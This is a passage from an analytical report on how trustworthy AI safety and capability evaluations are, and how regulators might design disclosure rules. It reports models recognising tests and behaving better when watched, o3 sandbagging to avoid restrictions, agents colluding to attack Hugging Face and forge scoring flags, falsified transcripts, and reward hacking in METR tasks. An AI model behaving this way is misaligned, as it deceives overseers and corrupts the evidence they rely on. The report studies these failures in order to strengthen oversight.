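The regulator could also set a minimum budget for attempts, tools and tokens. Developers would have little reason to exceed it, so the regulator would have to raise it as models improve. It would also help to require developers to put in as much effort as they do on the tests they advertise, which is easier to check than a promise to try hard. For example, if Birch gives its model ten hours and a full set of tools for the programming test in its launch announcement, it would have to do the same for the cyberattack test.

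The strongest defence is to have the model tested by people who want it to succeed, such as an outside team paid a bonus for each additional task solved. Such a team has the opposite incentive to the developer's. The team needs a version of the model without safeguards, enough time and some knowledge of how the model works. Each additional person with this access makes theft or misuse a little more likely. SecureBio had four days with GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that developers may also be reluctant to give enough time. Outside teams do not solve the problem of a model that itself chooses to underperform, which the next section covers.

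### Who should run the test?

Most of these defences need someone other than the developer to hold the secret items, count the runs or buy the released product, but that outsider may not be neutral. Singh and colleagues found that models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's contests on Chatbot Arena, compared with at most 3.3% for models from the small company Reka. Developers whose models appear in more contests get more user data to train on. LMArena says that it shows the best models more often because users prefer them, and that large companies often have several of the best. That may fully explain the gap, but the rule still gave the leaders an advantage in staying ahead.

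Paid evaluators have a more direct conflict of interest. If Aster chooses and pays its tester and decides how much access to give, a tester that wants more work has a reason to avoid harsh conclusions. A regulator could instead assign testers to developers, pay the testers from a common fund to which every developer contributes, and guarantee them time and access. Aster could no longer drop a tester for finding a problem, though the tester might know its systems less well and the release might take longer.

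A government institute depends less on the companies for money, but it may lack staff and computers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, already evaluates models, but people in the industry worry that it has too little expertise and funding to examine the most advanced ones, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Companies that would prefer to supervise themselves have an interest in raising this concern, but it may still be valid.

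Three of those companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are planning their own standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working on the body with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027.

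A planned standards authority for frontier AI would be modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that the authority would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the Trump administration. ETV Bharat adds that the companies were still considering whether the authority should test models itself.

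According to the September reports, which rely largely on unnamed sources, the companies had approached candidates for chief executive but had not announced one. Nobody had set out what the authority could do to a member that broke its rules. It is unclear how far the plan had advanced by December.

Such a body could be quite effective at keeping results comparable. The members compete, so each would want the others to run the test properly and would have the expertise to notice tricks. They have much less reason to disagree about how strict the test should be, since all of them gain from a scenario that every member's model passes. A public regulator could therefore choose the risks and set the thresholds itself, and leave the details of test conditions to the authority. The authority would also need members beyond the three founders. ETV Bharat reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark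 Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products. Unless the law made the test compulsory, Meta could stay out and publish whatever results it liked.

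## Can the model itself distort the result?

An outside tester with secret test items can stop a developer from picking its best run, but can't be sure the model behaves in the test as it does in use. Even if the developer is honest, the model may recognise the test and behave differently, satisfy the scoring rule without doing the task, or perform below its ability. Training can produce this behaviour without anything like human intent, because it reinforces whatever earns a good score, which can include responding to signs of a test.

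Suppose Aster's model complies with 1% of harmful requests when it recognises a test and 6% otherwise. It recognises 80% of the test items and never takes a real request for a test. The test result is

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6% = 2%,

but in use the rate is 6%. If Birch's model complies with 4% in both settings, the test ranks Aster's model as safer when it is actually worse. More items would not help, because they would only narrow the confidence interval around 2%.

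The distortion depends on how often the model recognises the test and on how much recognition changes its behaviour. A model that recognised every item but behaved the same would still give an accurate result. Most measurements cover only how often the model recognises the test.

### How often models recognise a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell 413 records of tests from 333 records of real use when asked. Given one record of each kind, the weakest models rated the test as more test-like about 76% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 89% of the time (guessing would give 50%). The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than the older ones. Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit on unprompted recognition, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted.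 The study doesn't measure whether models act on what they recognise.

Testers can also count how often a model's written reasoning mentions being tested. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a finding from OpenAI's work with Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. One stage of o3's training was meant to improve capabilities and included no alignment tests. During that stage, the share of samples in alignment tests that mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, while the share in capability tests stayed at zero. The table adds figures from OpenAI's model report on GPT-6 Astra.

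| Model | Setting | Samples mentioning a test |
|---|---|---|
| o3, early in the training stage | Alignment tests | 2% |
| o3, late in the training stage | Alignment tests | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's tests, extra high effort | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, extra high effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, maximum effort | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated work at OpenAI | 2.8% |
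| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated work at OpenAI | 9.6% |
| Several models | The original work at OpenAI | 0.76% |

These rates come from different tests, so only rows with the same setting are comparable. The trend extends beyond OpenAI. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than its earlier models did.

The number of times a model mentions being tested is a lower limit on how often it recognises a test, because it can recognise one without writing this down. The news site Transformer points out that Astra writes down less than its predecessors, so its true rate of recognition may be higher. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internals of six models and found that all six represented test prompts and real-use prompts differently. That method can detect recognition that a model doesn't write down, but it requires access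 to those internals.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The best evidence comes from experiments that alter a model's recognition that it is being tested while keeping the test the same. Hobbhahn's *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes one from Apollo's work with OpenAI. The model misbehaved covertly more often when researchers removed its reasoning about being tested, and less often when they inserted such reasoning. The effect was clear but partial, perhaps because deleting the text doesn't remove whatever produced it.

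Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's internal signals that it was being tested. According to a passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, this modestly increased some misbehaviour, in particular cooperation with harmful instructions, and had little effect on other tests. This suggests that the model may be somewhat easier to misuse than its test results indicate. However, wondering whether it is being tested may be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case it would protect real users too.

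Other studies report effects of different sizes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment by Abdelnabi and Salem in which even the direction of the effect varied between models. The five-point drop in Aster's example is therefore possible, but nobody could infer it from a recognition rate of 80%.

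Recognising a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. UK AISI put Astra in simulated cybersecurity tests where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra attacked targets on the simulated internet, for example by trying to insert malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra's reasoning often included the possibility that the environment was simulated. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly identified a simulation, the 12% rate would overstate the danger to real systems. But UK AISI notes that other developers' models had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them, so this explanation is not very reassuring.

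### Fixed and varied scenarios

A model can more easily recognise a scenario that is fixed and public. The test items may be in its training data, and even if they are secret, the law, news reports and research papers will describe the test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites evidence from Deckenbach and colleagues that models trained on information about evaluations may behave more safely, even when they never mention a test. A regulator that published its scenario could therefore see scores improve without any change in behaviour elsewhere.

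Varying the test items should make each one less familiar to the model, but if they share a recognisable style, a new random draw will look just as artificial as the last.

The evidence on whether models recognise fixed scenarios as tests more easily is indirect. In the study by Li and colleagues, three leading models classified records from a selection of benchmarks as tests more than 83% of the time on average, but the study did not compare fixed benchmarks with varied versions of the same tests. A regulator could make this comparison fairly cheaply by showing models old items, newly written items and real requests, and asking which are tests.

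### Passing without doing the task

A score is misleading if the model earns it in a way the test's designers did not intend. Evidence of this comes from the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit a security flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents (models working with tools) that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

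METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research found in six days at OpenAI. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from some 1,200 agents. The agents seemed to have carried out the attack mainly to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. They had worked out within hours how to generate valid flags, but assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented such a check. If the agents had submitted the flags, the test would have recorded successes on tasks that nobody could do.

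Impossible items can distort a score because a model can pass them only by cheating, but this also makes them useful for detecting cheating. After the break-in, OpenAI took some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and hid a second flag in a system outside the assigned target. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden system in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and solved 1.3% of the tasks properly. This is good evidence of improvement on this test, but OpenAI also found that Astra often reasoned about whether the task was intentionally impossible, so recognising the test may explain part of the result.

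Most cases have a much smaller effect on scores. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 reached answers in unintended ways 11 times on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. When Anthropic blocked the leaked answers and reran those problems, the model still answered eight correctly, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

A disclosure rule has to specify how to count tasks on which the model cheats. If a model solves 50 of 100 tasks properly, cheats on 20 and fails 30, the tester could report a score of 70% by counting cheating as success, 50% by counting it as failure, or 62.5% by dropping the affected tasks. Without a rule, two developers with identical results could report different scores.

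### Performing below ability

OpenAI and Apollo also gave o3 a knowledge test in which the model learned that scoring above a threshold would prevent its release. The late training checkpoint deliberately underperformed in 1.7% of samples, and the released version did so in 10.8%. Over the course of capability training, the model reasoned more about being evaluated in this test, but not in a variant where a *low* score would prevent release. Its reasoning apparently responded to the stated consequence, not just to the presence of a test.

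Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 also sometimes underperformed to avoid losing capabilities. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform on request without being caught by monitors designed to detect this, but this doesn't show that Astra tends to do so unasked.

A law that restricts models above a published threshold could create a similar incentive. If stronger safeguards applied at 50%, a model able to complete 55% of the tasks could score 49.5% by deliberately failing just a tenth of those. There is little evidence that current models do this in ordinary capability tests, where nobody tells them about such consequences. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR there is fairly strong evidence that current models are not gaming tasks for goals beyond the task at hand. But a regulator can't tell from a low score alone whether a model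 failed deliberately.

### Making the test more realistic

If the model can't tell the test from real use, it can't behave differently in the two. OpenAI came fairly close to such a test by taking 54,218 past tasks from its own staff and having Astra produce the next step with simulated tools. Another model was shown each original step alongside Astra's version and asked to pick the original. It chose Astra's version 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. The table above shows that Astra's reasoning still had signs of test recognition more often than the original work did.

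This kind of realism conflicts with giving every developer the same test, because the tasks came from OpenAI's private records, which it could hardly give to a competitor. A regulator could instead prescribe how each developer samples and scores its own traffic, but differences between developers' results might then reflect their different users.

A scenario may also seem realistic only to some models. Hobbhahn says that testers sometimes have to adapt a scenario to a model's false beliefs. In one test involving a successor to OpenAI's o4-mini, the model being tested rejected any name but GPT-5 for the next model until the testers changed the whole set-up. A scenario revised to convince Aster's model might therefore seem absurd to Birch's.

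### Reading the transcripts

Testers could not have learned from scores alone why the agents attacked Hugging Face, so they need to read what the model did and the reasoning it wrote. But agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, if only on a small scale. METR also had so many transcripts that it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. A rule should at least require testers to store the records where the model can't alter them.

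Transcripts are less useful for finding cases where a model recognises a test without saying so or fails on purpose. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models exploited flaws in their tasks but very rarely mentioned being tested. Astra's reasoning also reveals misconduct less often than that of earlier OpenAI models. Publishing the underlying evidence, as Cotra proposes, would let more people look for problems, but they could find only what the model wrote or did.

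### Comparing the test with use

Records of real use can show the gap directly, even if nobody knows what the model recognised. With 1,000 test requests and 1,000 comparable real ones, the difference between Aster's 2% and 6% would be about 4.6 standard errors. Comparable requests are hard to find, however, because a test full of disguised requests should produce more failures than ordinary traffic. Rare behaviour also requires large samples. In OpenAI's simulation, Astra received only 34 flags for serious misbehaviour in the 54,218 tasks.

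### Requiring a statement of mentions

Li and colleagues recommend reporting measures of test recognition alongside safety results. The simplest measure is the share of runs in which the model mentioned being tested, which takes little work to calculate once the tester has the transcripts. A developer could also report the results separately for runs with and without a mention.

That split would correct only a small part of the error. Suppose Aster's model mentions the test on half of the items it recognises, or 40 out of 100. The other 60 consist of 40 that it recognises silently and 20 that it does not recognise. Its compliance rate on those 60 is

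(40 × 1% + 20 × 6%) / 60 ≈ 2.7%,

still less than half of the 6% in use. In practice, the two groups may also differ in difficulty, since blatantly harmful requests are probably both easier to recognise as tests and easier to refuse.

Mention rates also depend on how testers measure them. Astra's rate rose from 41.1% to 50.6% with more reasoning effort. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI's report on Astra gives 27.7%, while the news site Forkast reports that Apollo found 43% for one checkpoint of that model. A rule would have to specify the checkpoint, the effort setting and the definition of a mention, and give whoever counts the mentions access to the full reasoning.

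A regulator should not reward a low rate of mentioning tests, because a developer could lower the rate by training the model not to mention them. In one of OpenAI's tests, on falsifying logs, reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% in a late training checkpoint of o3 to 2.7% in the released model, while misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI does not yet know whether o3 learned to behave well for the right reasons or just stopped writing down its other reasons.

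A high rate of mentioning the test is more informative, because it is a reason to discount a good result. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even so, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model mentioned being tested so often and the testing period was short. A disclosure rule could likewise treat a good safety result as inconclusive when the model often mentions being tested.

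## What does a reported range tell the reader?

A developer who reports a range instead of a single score acknowledges some uncertainty, but a result of "58–77%" could be the lowest and highest scores from several runs, a confidence interval, or the range of results across several harnesses or several scoring rules. These ranges measure different things, and adding more runs affects them differently.

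| Kind of range | Question it answers | Effect of more runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest and highest run | How far apart were the results the tester happened to get? | Usually widens |
| Confidence interval | Which true scores fit this result, allowing for chance? | Narrows, up to a point |
| Spread across harnesses or versions of the test | How much does the result depend on the set-up? | Hardly changes |
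| Spread across scoring choices | How much does the result depend on what counts as success? | Hardly changes |

### The lowest and highest run

LiveMCPBench tests whether a model can complete tasks with a large collection of software tools. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) ran one model on its 95 tasks 23 times with the same set-up. The model passed 55 tasks (57.9%) in the worst run and 73 (76.8%) in the best. The average was 69.4%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Some of this variation came from the model and some from the automatic grader, which writes new marking criteria for every task in each run.

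The more often a tester runs the test, the more likely it is to get an unusually good or bad result. If the scores follow a bell curve, the expected gap between the lowest and highest is twice the expected gain from choosing the best run, which an earlier section calculated. With a standard deviation of 5.4 points, this gives:

| Runs | Expected gap between lowest and highest |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points |
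| 3 | 9 points |
| 5 | 13 points |
| 10 | 17 points |
| 23 | 21 points |
| 50 | 24 points |

The actual gap of 18.9 points is therefore unremarkable for 23 runs. If Aster had run the test three times and Birch 23 times, with equally variable models, Aster would typically report a range less than half as wide. Its model would look more consistent only because Aster had tested it less. A rule that requires the lowest and highest results should also fix the number of runs. The standard deviation is a better measure of consistency because it does not keep growing as the tester adds runs.

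However, no measure of consistency is reliable with very few runs. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents speed up existing programs, gives three results for each of eight agents. The gap between lowest and highest was 1.0 point for the agent Hy3 and 7.4 points for Hy4-Preview, but the data do not show that any agent is more consistent than another. If all eight agents had the same standard deviation of about 2.4 points, the average in these data, 95% of such gaps would fall between roughly 0.7 and 9 points, as all eight did.

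A narrow range can also hide erratic behaviour on individual items. *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, reports five runs of one model with a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. Of the 32 test situations, the model passed 15 every time and failed one every time. Its results on the other 16 changed between runs, but the changes largely cancelled out in the total.

The range of scores across single runs does not show how many tasks a model can solve when a user can try again. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% in all five. If the tasks had been cyberattacks, the 52.9% would have been the most relevant figure for a regulator, although it lies far outside the range of single-run scores.

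### What repeated runs leave out

Repeated runs on the same items show how much a model's answers vary. They do not show how its score would change on other items of the same kind. Miller separates the two sources of error in a formula, which one can write as

variance of the score = (D + A/K) / n.

Here n is the number of items and K the number of answers to each. D is the variance in the model's success rate across items, and A is the variance of its answers to a single item, averaged over all items. More runs reduce only A/K. In Miller's example, the model's success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so D is 1/12 and A is 1/6. On 200 items, the standard error would then be 3.5 percentage points with one run, 2.9 with two and 2.2 with ten. It would not fall below 2.0 with any number of runs.

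The two errors can differ greatly in size. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a test of how quickly models operate a computer, reports a score of 90.82 ± 1.79% for GPT-6 Astra on 50 tasks. The 1.79 is the standard deviation of five runs, and it is small because Astra got the same score every time on 48 of the 50 tasks. The choice of tasks alone gives the score a standard error of about 3 to 4 points, so it could easily have been several points higher or lower with 50 other tasks of the same kind. A reader who took "± 1.79" for a 95% confidence interval would think the result far more precise than it is.

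Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, accepts one reason to ignore the error from the choice of items: the reader cares only about those items. This can be true of a driving test with a published list of questions, but it is rarely true of a safety disclosure, because users will not limit themselves to the 200 requests in the test.

Confidence intervals can also be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Messing's finding that the standard errors from typical test procedures are 40–60% too small. A "95%" interval calculated from such an error would contain the true value only about 57–76% of the time. On LiveMCPBench, the simple formula gives a single run a standard error of 4.7 points, which should cover both sources of error, but the scores varied by more than that between runs on the *same* tasks. With 23 runs this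 could be chance, but some runs may have gone better or worse as a whole, which the formula does not allow for.

### Spread across harnesses

A confidence interval usually applies to one set-up. Bjarnason and colleagues ran the model Devstral-2 on the same 500 programming tasks ten times with each of two harnesses.

| Model | Average on nano-agent | Average on R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 34.9% |
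| DeepSWE-preview | 31.4% | 34.4% |

Devstral-2's ten scores ranged from 61.8% to 65.0% on one harness and from 32.2% to 37.0% on the other. Either range alone suggests that its score is known to within a few points. A reader who saw only the nano-agent results would also think Devstral-2 twice as good as DeepSWE-preview, while on R2E-Gym the two were level. (DeepSWE-preview's developers had used R2E-Gym to train it.)

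A range across harnesses has no confidence level, because the harnesses are not a random sample from a defined set. Its width depends on which harnesses the tester includes. A developer could extend the range for a dangerous capability downward by adding a poor harness, and a careless reader might then take the middle of the range as the best estimate. This is another reason to report the result on each harness separately.

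### Overlapping intervals

Suppose that Aster scores 60 ± 5 and Birch 68 ± 5, where both are 95% confidence intervals from independent tests. The intervals overlap between 63 and 65, and readers often conclude that the models might be equally good. They should look at the interval for the difference instead:

68 − 60 ± √(5² + 5²) = 8 ± 7.1.

The interval for the difference runs from 0.9 to 15.1 and does not include zero, so the difference is statistically significant. Its margin of error is smaller than the two scores' margins added together, because Aster's score is unlikely to be 5 points too low at the same time as Birch's is 5 points too high. With intervals this wide, a gap of more than 7.1 points is significant, but the intervals overlap until the gap exceeds 10, so overlap does not rule out a significant difference. If two such intervals do not overlap, the difference is significant.

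A non-significant difference does not prove that two models are equal. If Birch had scored 63, the difference would be 3 ± 7.1, which is consistent with Birch being 10 points better or 4 points worse. This gives developers a bad incentive, because a company is more likely to be able to report "no significant decline in safety" since its last model if it runs a small test than if it runs a large one.

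An equivalence test removes that advantage. The rule sets a margin in advance, say 2 points, and the developer may claim that safety has not changed only if the whole interval for the difference lies within that margin. *A Calibrated Instrument* uses this method. A developer with an interval of 0 ± 7.1 would have to test more before making the claim.

### Comparing models item by item

As noted earlier, the difference between two models is more precise when both answer the same items. Its variance is then

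(V₁ + V₂ − 2C) / n,

where V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the two models' item scores, and C is the covariance, which is positive when the models tend to succeed on the same items. For example, Aster's model might pass 120 of 200 items and Birch's 136, as follows:

| | Birch passes | Birch fails |
|---|---|---|
| Aster passes | 108 | 12 |
| Aster fails | 28 | 52 |

A reader who has only the two totals and treats them as independent gets a difference of 8 ± 9.4 points, which is inconclusive. The formula above gives 8 ± 6.1, which is significant. The 160 items on which the models had the same outcome do not help to rank them. Of the other 40, Birch did better on 28 and Aster on 12. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 2% of the time.

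This method requires both models' results on every item. Developers could publish these under item numbers without revealing the questions. Where they have not, readers can use Wang's rule of thumb, based on comparisons of more than 100,000 pairs of models, that the standard error of the paired difference is usually about the same as that of a single score. If Aster's 60 ± 5 and Birch's 68 ± 5 had come from the same items, the difference would be about 8 ± 5.

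Extra runs also help more in a paired comparison, because pairing cancels out much of the variation in question difficulty and random variation in answers makes up more of what is left. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, a gap between typical models has to be about 11 points to be significant without pairing and 8 points with it. If the tester also averages many answers to each question, 2 to 4 points are enough. The number of runs needed still rises quickly as the gap shrinks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation for SWE-bench Verified in which detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine runs and detecting a 1-point gain takes 36.

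Comparing many models also produces false differences. Models from twelve developers form 66 pairs, so even if all the models were equally good, about three pairs would show a "significant" difference at the 95% level. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) compared six models on 1,497 shared questions and concluded that claims about their ranking hold up only if the analysis matches the models' answers by question and adjusts for the number of comparisons. A regulator that publishes a league table should do both, or show models it cannot separate as tied.

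### When a test finds no failures

Aster tests its model on 300 independent harmful requests, and the model complies with none. If the model's true failure rate were r, the chance of this result would be (1 − r)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when r is about 1%, so the 95% confidence range for the failure rate is 0 to about 1%. At a rate of 1%, a million such requests would produce about 10,000 harmful answers.

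This limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials, which gives 1.5% for 200 requests. That is lower than the 1.9% at the top of the two-sided Wilson interval given earlier because this limit is one-sided.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate not excluded |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

A reported rate of 0% needs the number of trials beside it. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model went beyond the authorised target in 0% of runs in a test based on the Hugging Face break-in. Even 50 runs without a failure would be enough to show a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, which went beyond the target about half the time. Showing that Astra does this less than once in 1,000 attempts would take about 3,000 runs without a failure.

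A developer can report a lower failure rate than another and still have much weaker evidence that its model is safe, because it ran fewer trials. If Aster reports no failures in 100 trials and Birch reports one in 10,000, Aster has the lower rate, 0% against 0.01%. But Aster's result is consistent with a true rate of up to 3%, and Birch's with one of only up to about 0.05%.

These limits depend on the trials being independent and the grader catching every failure. If Aster wrote its 300 requests by rewording 30 basic ones, the test might provide little more information than 30 independent trials, for which the limit is almost 10%. If the grader catches only half of the harmful answers, the limit for 300 independent requests doubles to about 2%. Direct counting is impractical for the rarest and worst failures, because showing that a rate is below one in a million would take three million trials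 without a failure.

### Scoring choices and METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

The choice of scoring rule can move a result outside the range of the runs. In *Accelerate Bench*, Hy3 scored between 11.2% and 12.2% in its three rounds, but its headline score is 9.8% because the benchmark uses the median of the three results for each task. Repeated runs also cannot reveal errors that the grader makes every time. Vaghasiya and colleagues had experts review one set of LiveMCPBench results, and the experts disagreed with the grader on 29 of the 95 tasks.

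The effect was far larger when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The model itself usually takes much less time than the expert.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and records their times, then runs the model six times on each task. It fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time t. One can write the curve as

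chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. With a two-hour horizon and b = 1, a model would complete 67% of one-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task did not allow. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any public model it had tested on the same harness. It calculated the horizon in three ways.

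| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because discarding the attempts in which the model cheated left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Additional attempts at those tasks without cheating would narrow that interval. But if the model kept cheating as often, more runs would not make the three estimates converge, because they come from different ways of scoring the same behaviour. The interval of 5 to 40 hours does not contain either of the other two estimates.

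None of the three treatments cleanly measures what the model can do without cheating. Counting every attempt to cheat as a failure underrates a model that could have solved some of those tasks properly. Discarding the attempts assumes that the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on similar ones where it did not cheat, which is doubtful because a model may cheat mostly when it is stuck. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model can pass by any means.

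METR did not consider any of the figures robust. Instead, it used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones at software and research tasks. If METR had published only "11.3 hours (5 to 40)", readers would have had no reason to suspect how much the figure depended on one scoring decision.

Less visible choices also affect the horizon. In March, METR (2026) estimated that other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) found that random error in the human times widened the confidence intervals by only 14%, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3.

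An error that affects all models equally matters less for comparisons. In ErnestScribbler's variations, the time it takes for the best horizon to double changed by less than 10%. But some changes affect models unequally. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% (METR, 2026). The ratio of GPT-5's estimate to GPT-4's therefore grew by a factor of 2.4 or 3.6, depending on the version of GPT-4, although none of the models had changed.

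The scale can mislead a reader who compares the widths of two ranges. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes. A range from 3 to 30 minutes therefore covers a smaller difference in ability than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both span a factor of ten.

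METR has since added tasks that would take people much longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks should make high estimates more precise, but evaluators must still decide how to count cheating. A disclosure rule should fix one way of counting it in advance. It should also require the results under the other ways, and the number of attempts affected, whenever those results would change the conclusion.

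## What is lost when results become midpoints or grades, and what should be reported instead?

Replacing a range with its midpoint, the value halfway between its two ends, or with a grade such as "Good" leaves out information that a reader may need, and a midpoint can also be badly wrong. Both are appealing because they are easier to read than a range, which is awkward to rank and doesn't fit easily into a headline or a purchasing rule.

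### Midpoints depend on two results

The 23 runs of LiveMCPBench by Vaghasiya and colleagues scored between 57.9% and 76.8%. The midpoint of that range is 67.35%, and the mean of the runs is 69.4%. The midpoint is lower because the worst run happened to be further from the mean than the best run was. If the model had passed 59 tasks in the worst run instead of 55, the midpoint would have risen by 2.1 points and the mean by only 0.2.

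Extra runs therefore make a midpoint only slightly more precise. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5.4 points, the standard error is 1.1 points for the mean of 23 runs and about 2.0 points for their midpoint. The mean of seven runs would be about as precise as that midpoint.

### Skewed and open-ended ranges

METR's standard estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. The midpoint of that interval is 22.5 hours, twice the estimate. When METR discarded the attempts in which the model cheated, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours and a midpoint of about 5,700 hours. The midpoints are higher than the estimates because both intervals extend much further above the estimate than below it.

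On a scale like this, midpoints can reverse a ranking. Suppose another model has an estimated horizon of 17 hours and an interval of 14 to 20. Its estimate is higher than Sol's (17 hours against 11.3), but its midpoint is lower (17 against 22.5), only because its interval is narrower.

Taking the midpoint on a logarithmic scale helps somewhat. The square root of 5 × 40 is about 14, fairly close to the estimate of 11.3. But the square root of 13 × 11,400 is about 385, more than five times the estimate of 71. METR already had the estimates, so nobody needs to reconstruct them from the intervals.

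A similar problem arises when a test finds no failures. By the limits given earlier, the failure rate could be anywhere from 0 to 5.8% after 50 trials without a failure, and from 0 to 0.3% after 1,000. The midpoints, 2.9% and 0.15%, differ only because the number of trials differs.

A result such as "at least 16 hours" has no upper end, so it has no midpoint. Anyone who wants one has to invent an upper end, and that choice determines the answer. Choosing 100 hours gives a midpoint of 58 hours, and choosing 1,000 gives 508. Leaving such results out is no better, because they tend to come from the most capable models.

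### Ranges that cross a limit

Suppose a rule allows a model to comply with at most 8% of harmful requests. Aster reports a range of 4–6% and Birch reports 0–10%. Both ranges have a midpoint of 5%, but only Birch's crosses the limit. If the ranges are 95% confidence intervals with roughly bell-shaped errors, Birch's true rate has about a 12% chance of exceeding 8%, while Aster's has almost none.

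If Birch's range instead came from testing the model on several harnesses, the 10% would be an actual result. The model would already have exceeded the limit on one harness, and readers given only the midpoint would not know that.

### Ranking and averaging midpoints

A regulator that receives only ranges may want to combine them. Suppose it knows that each true rate lies within these bands:

| Type of request | Aster | Birch |
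|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 0–10% | 3–5% |
| Fraud | 2–4% | 3–5% |
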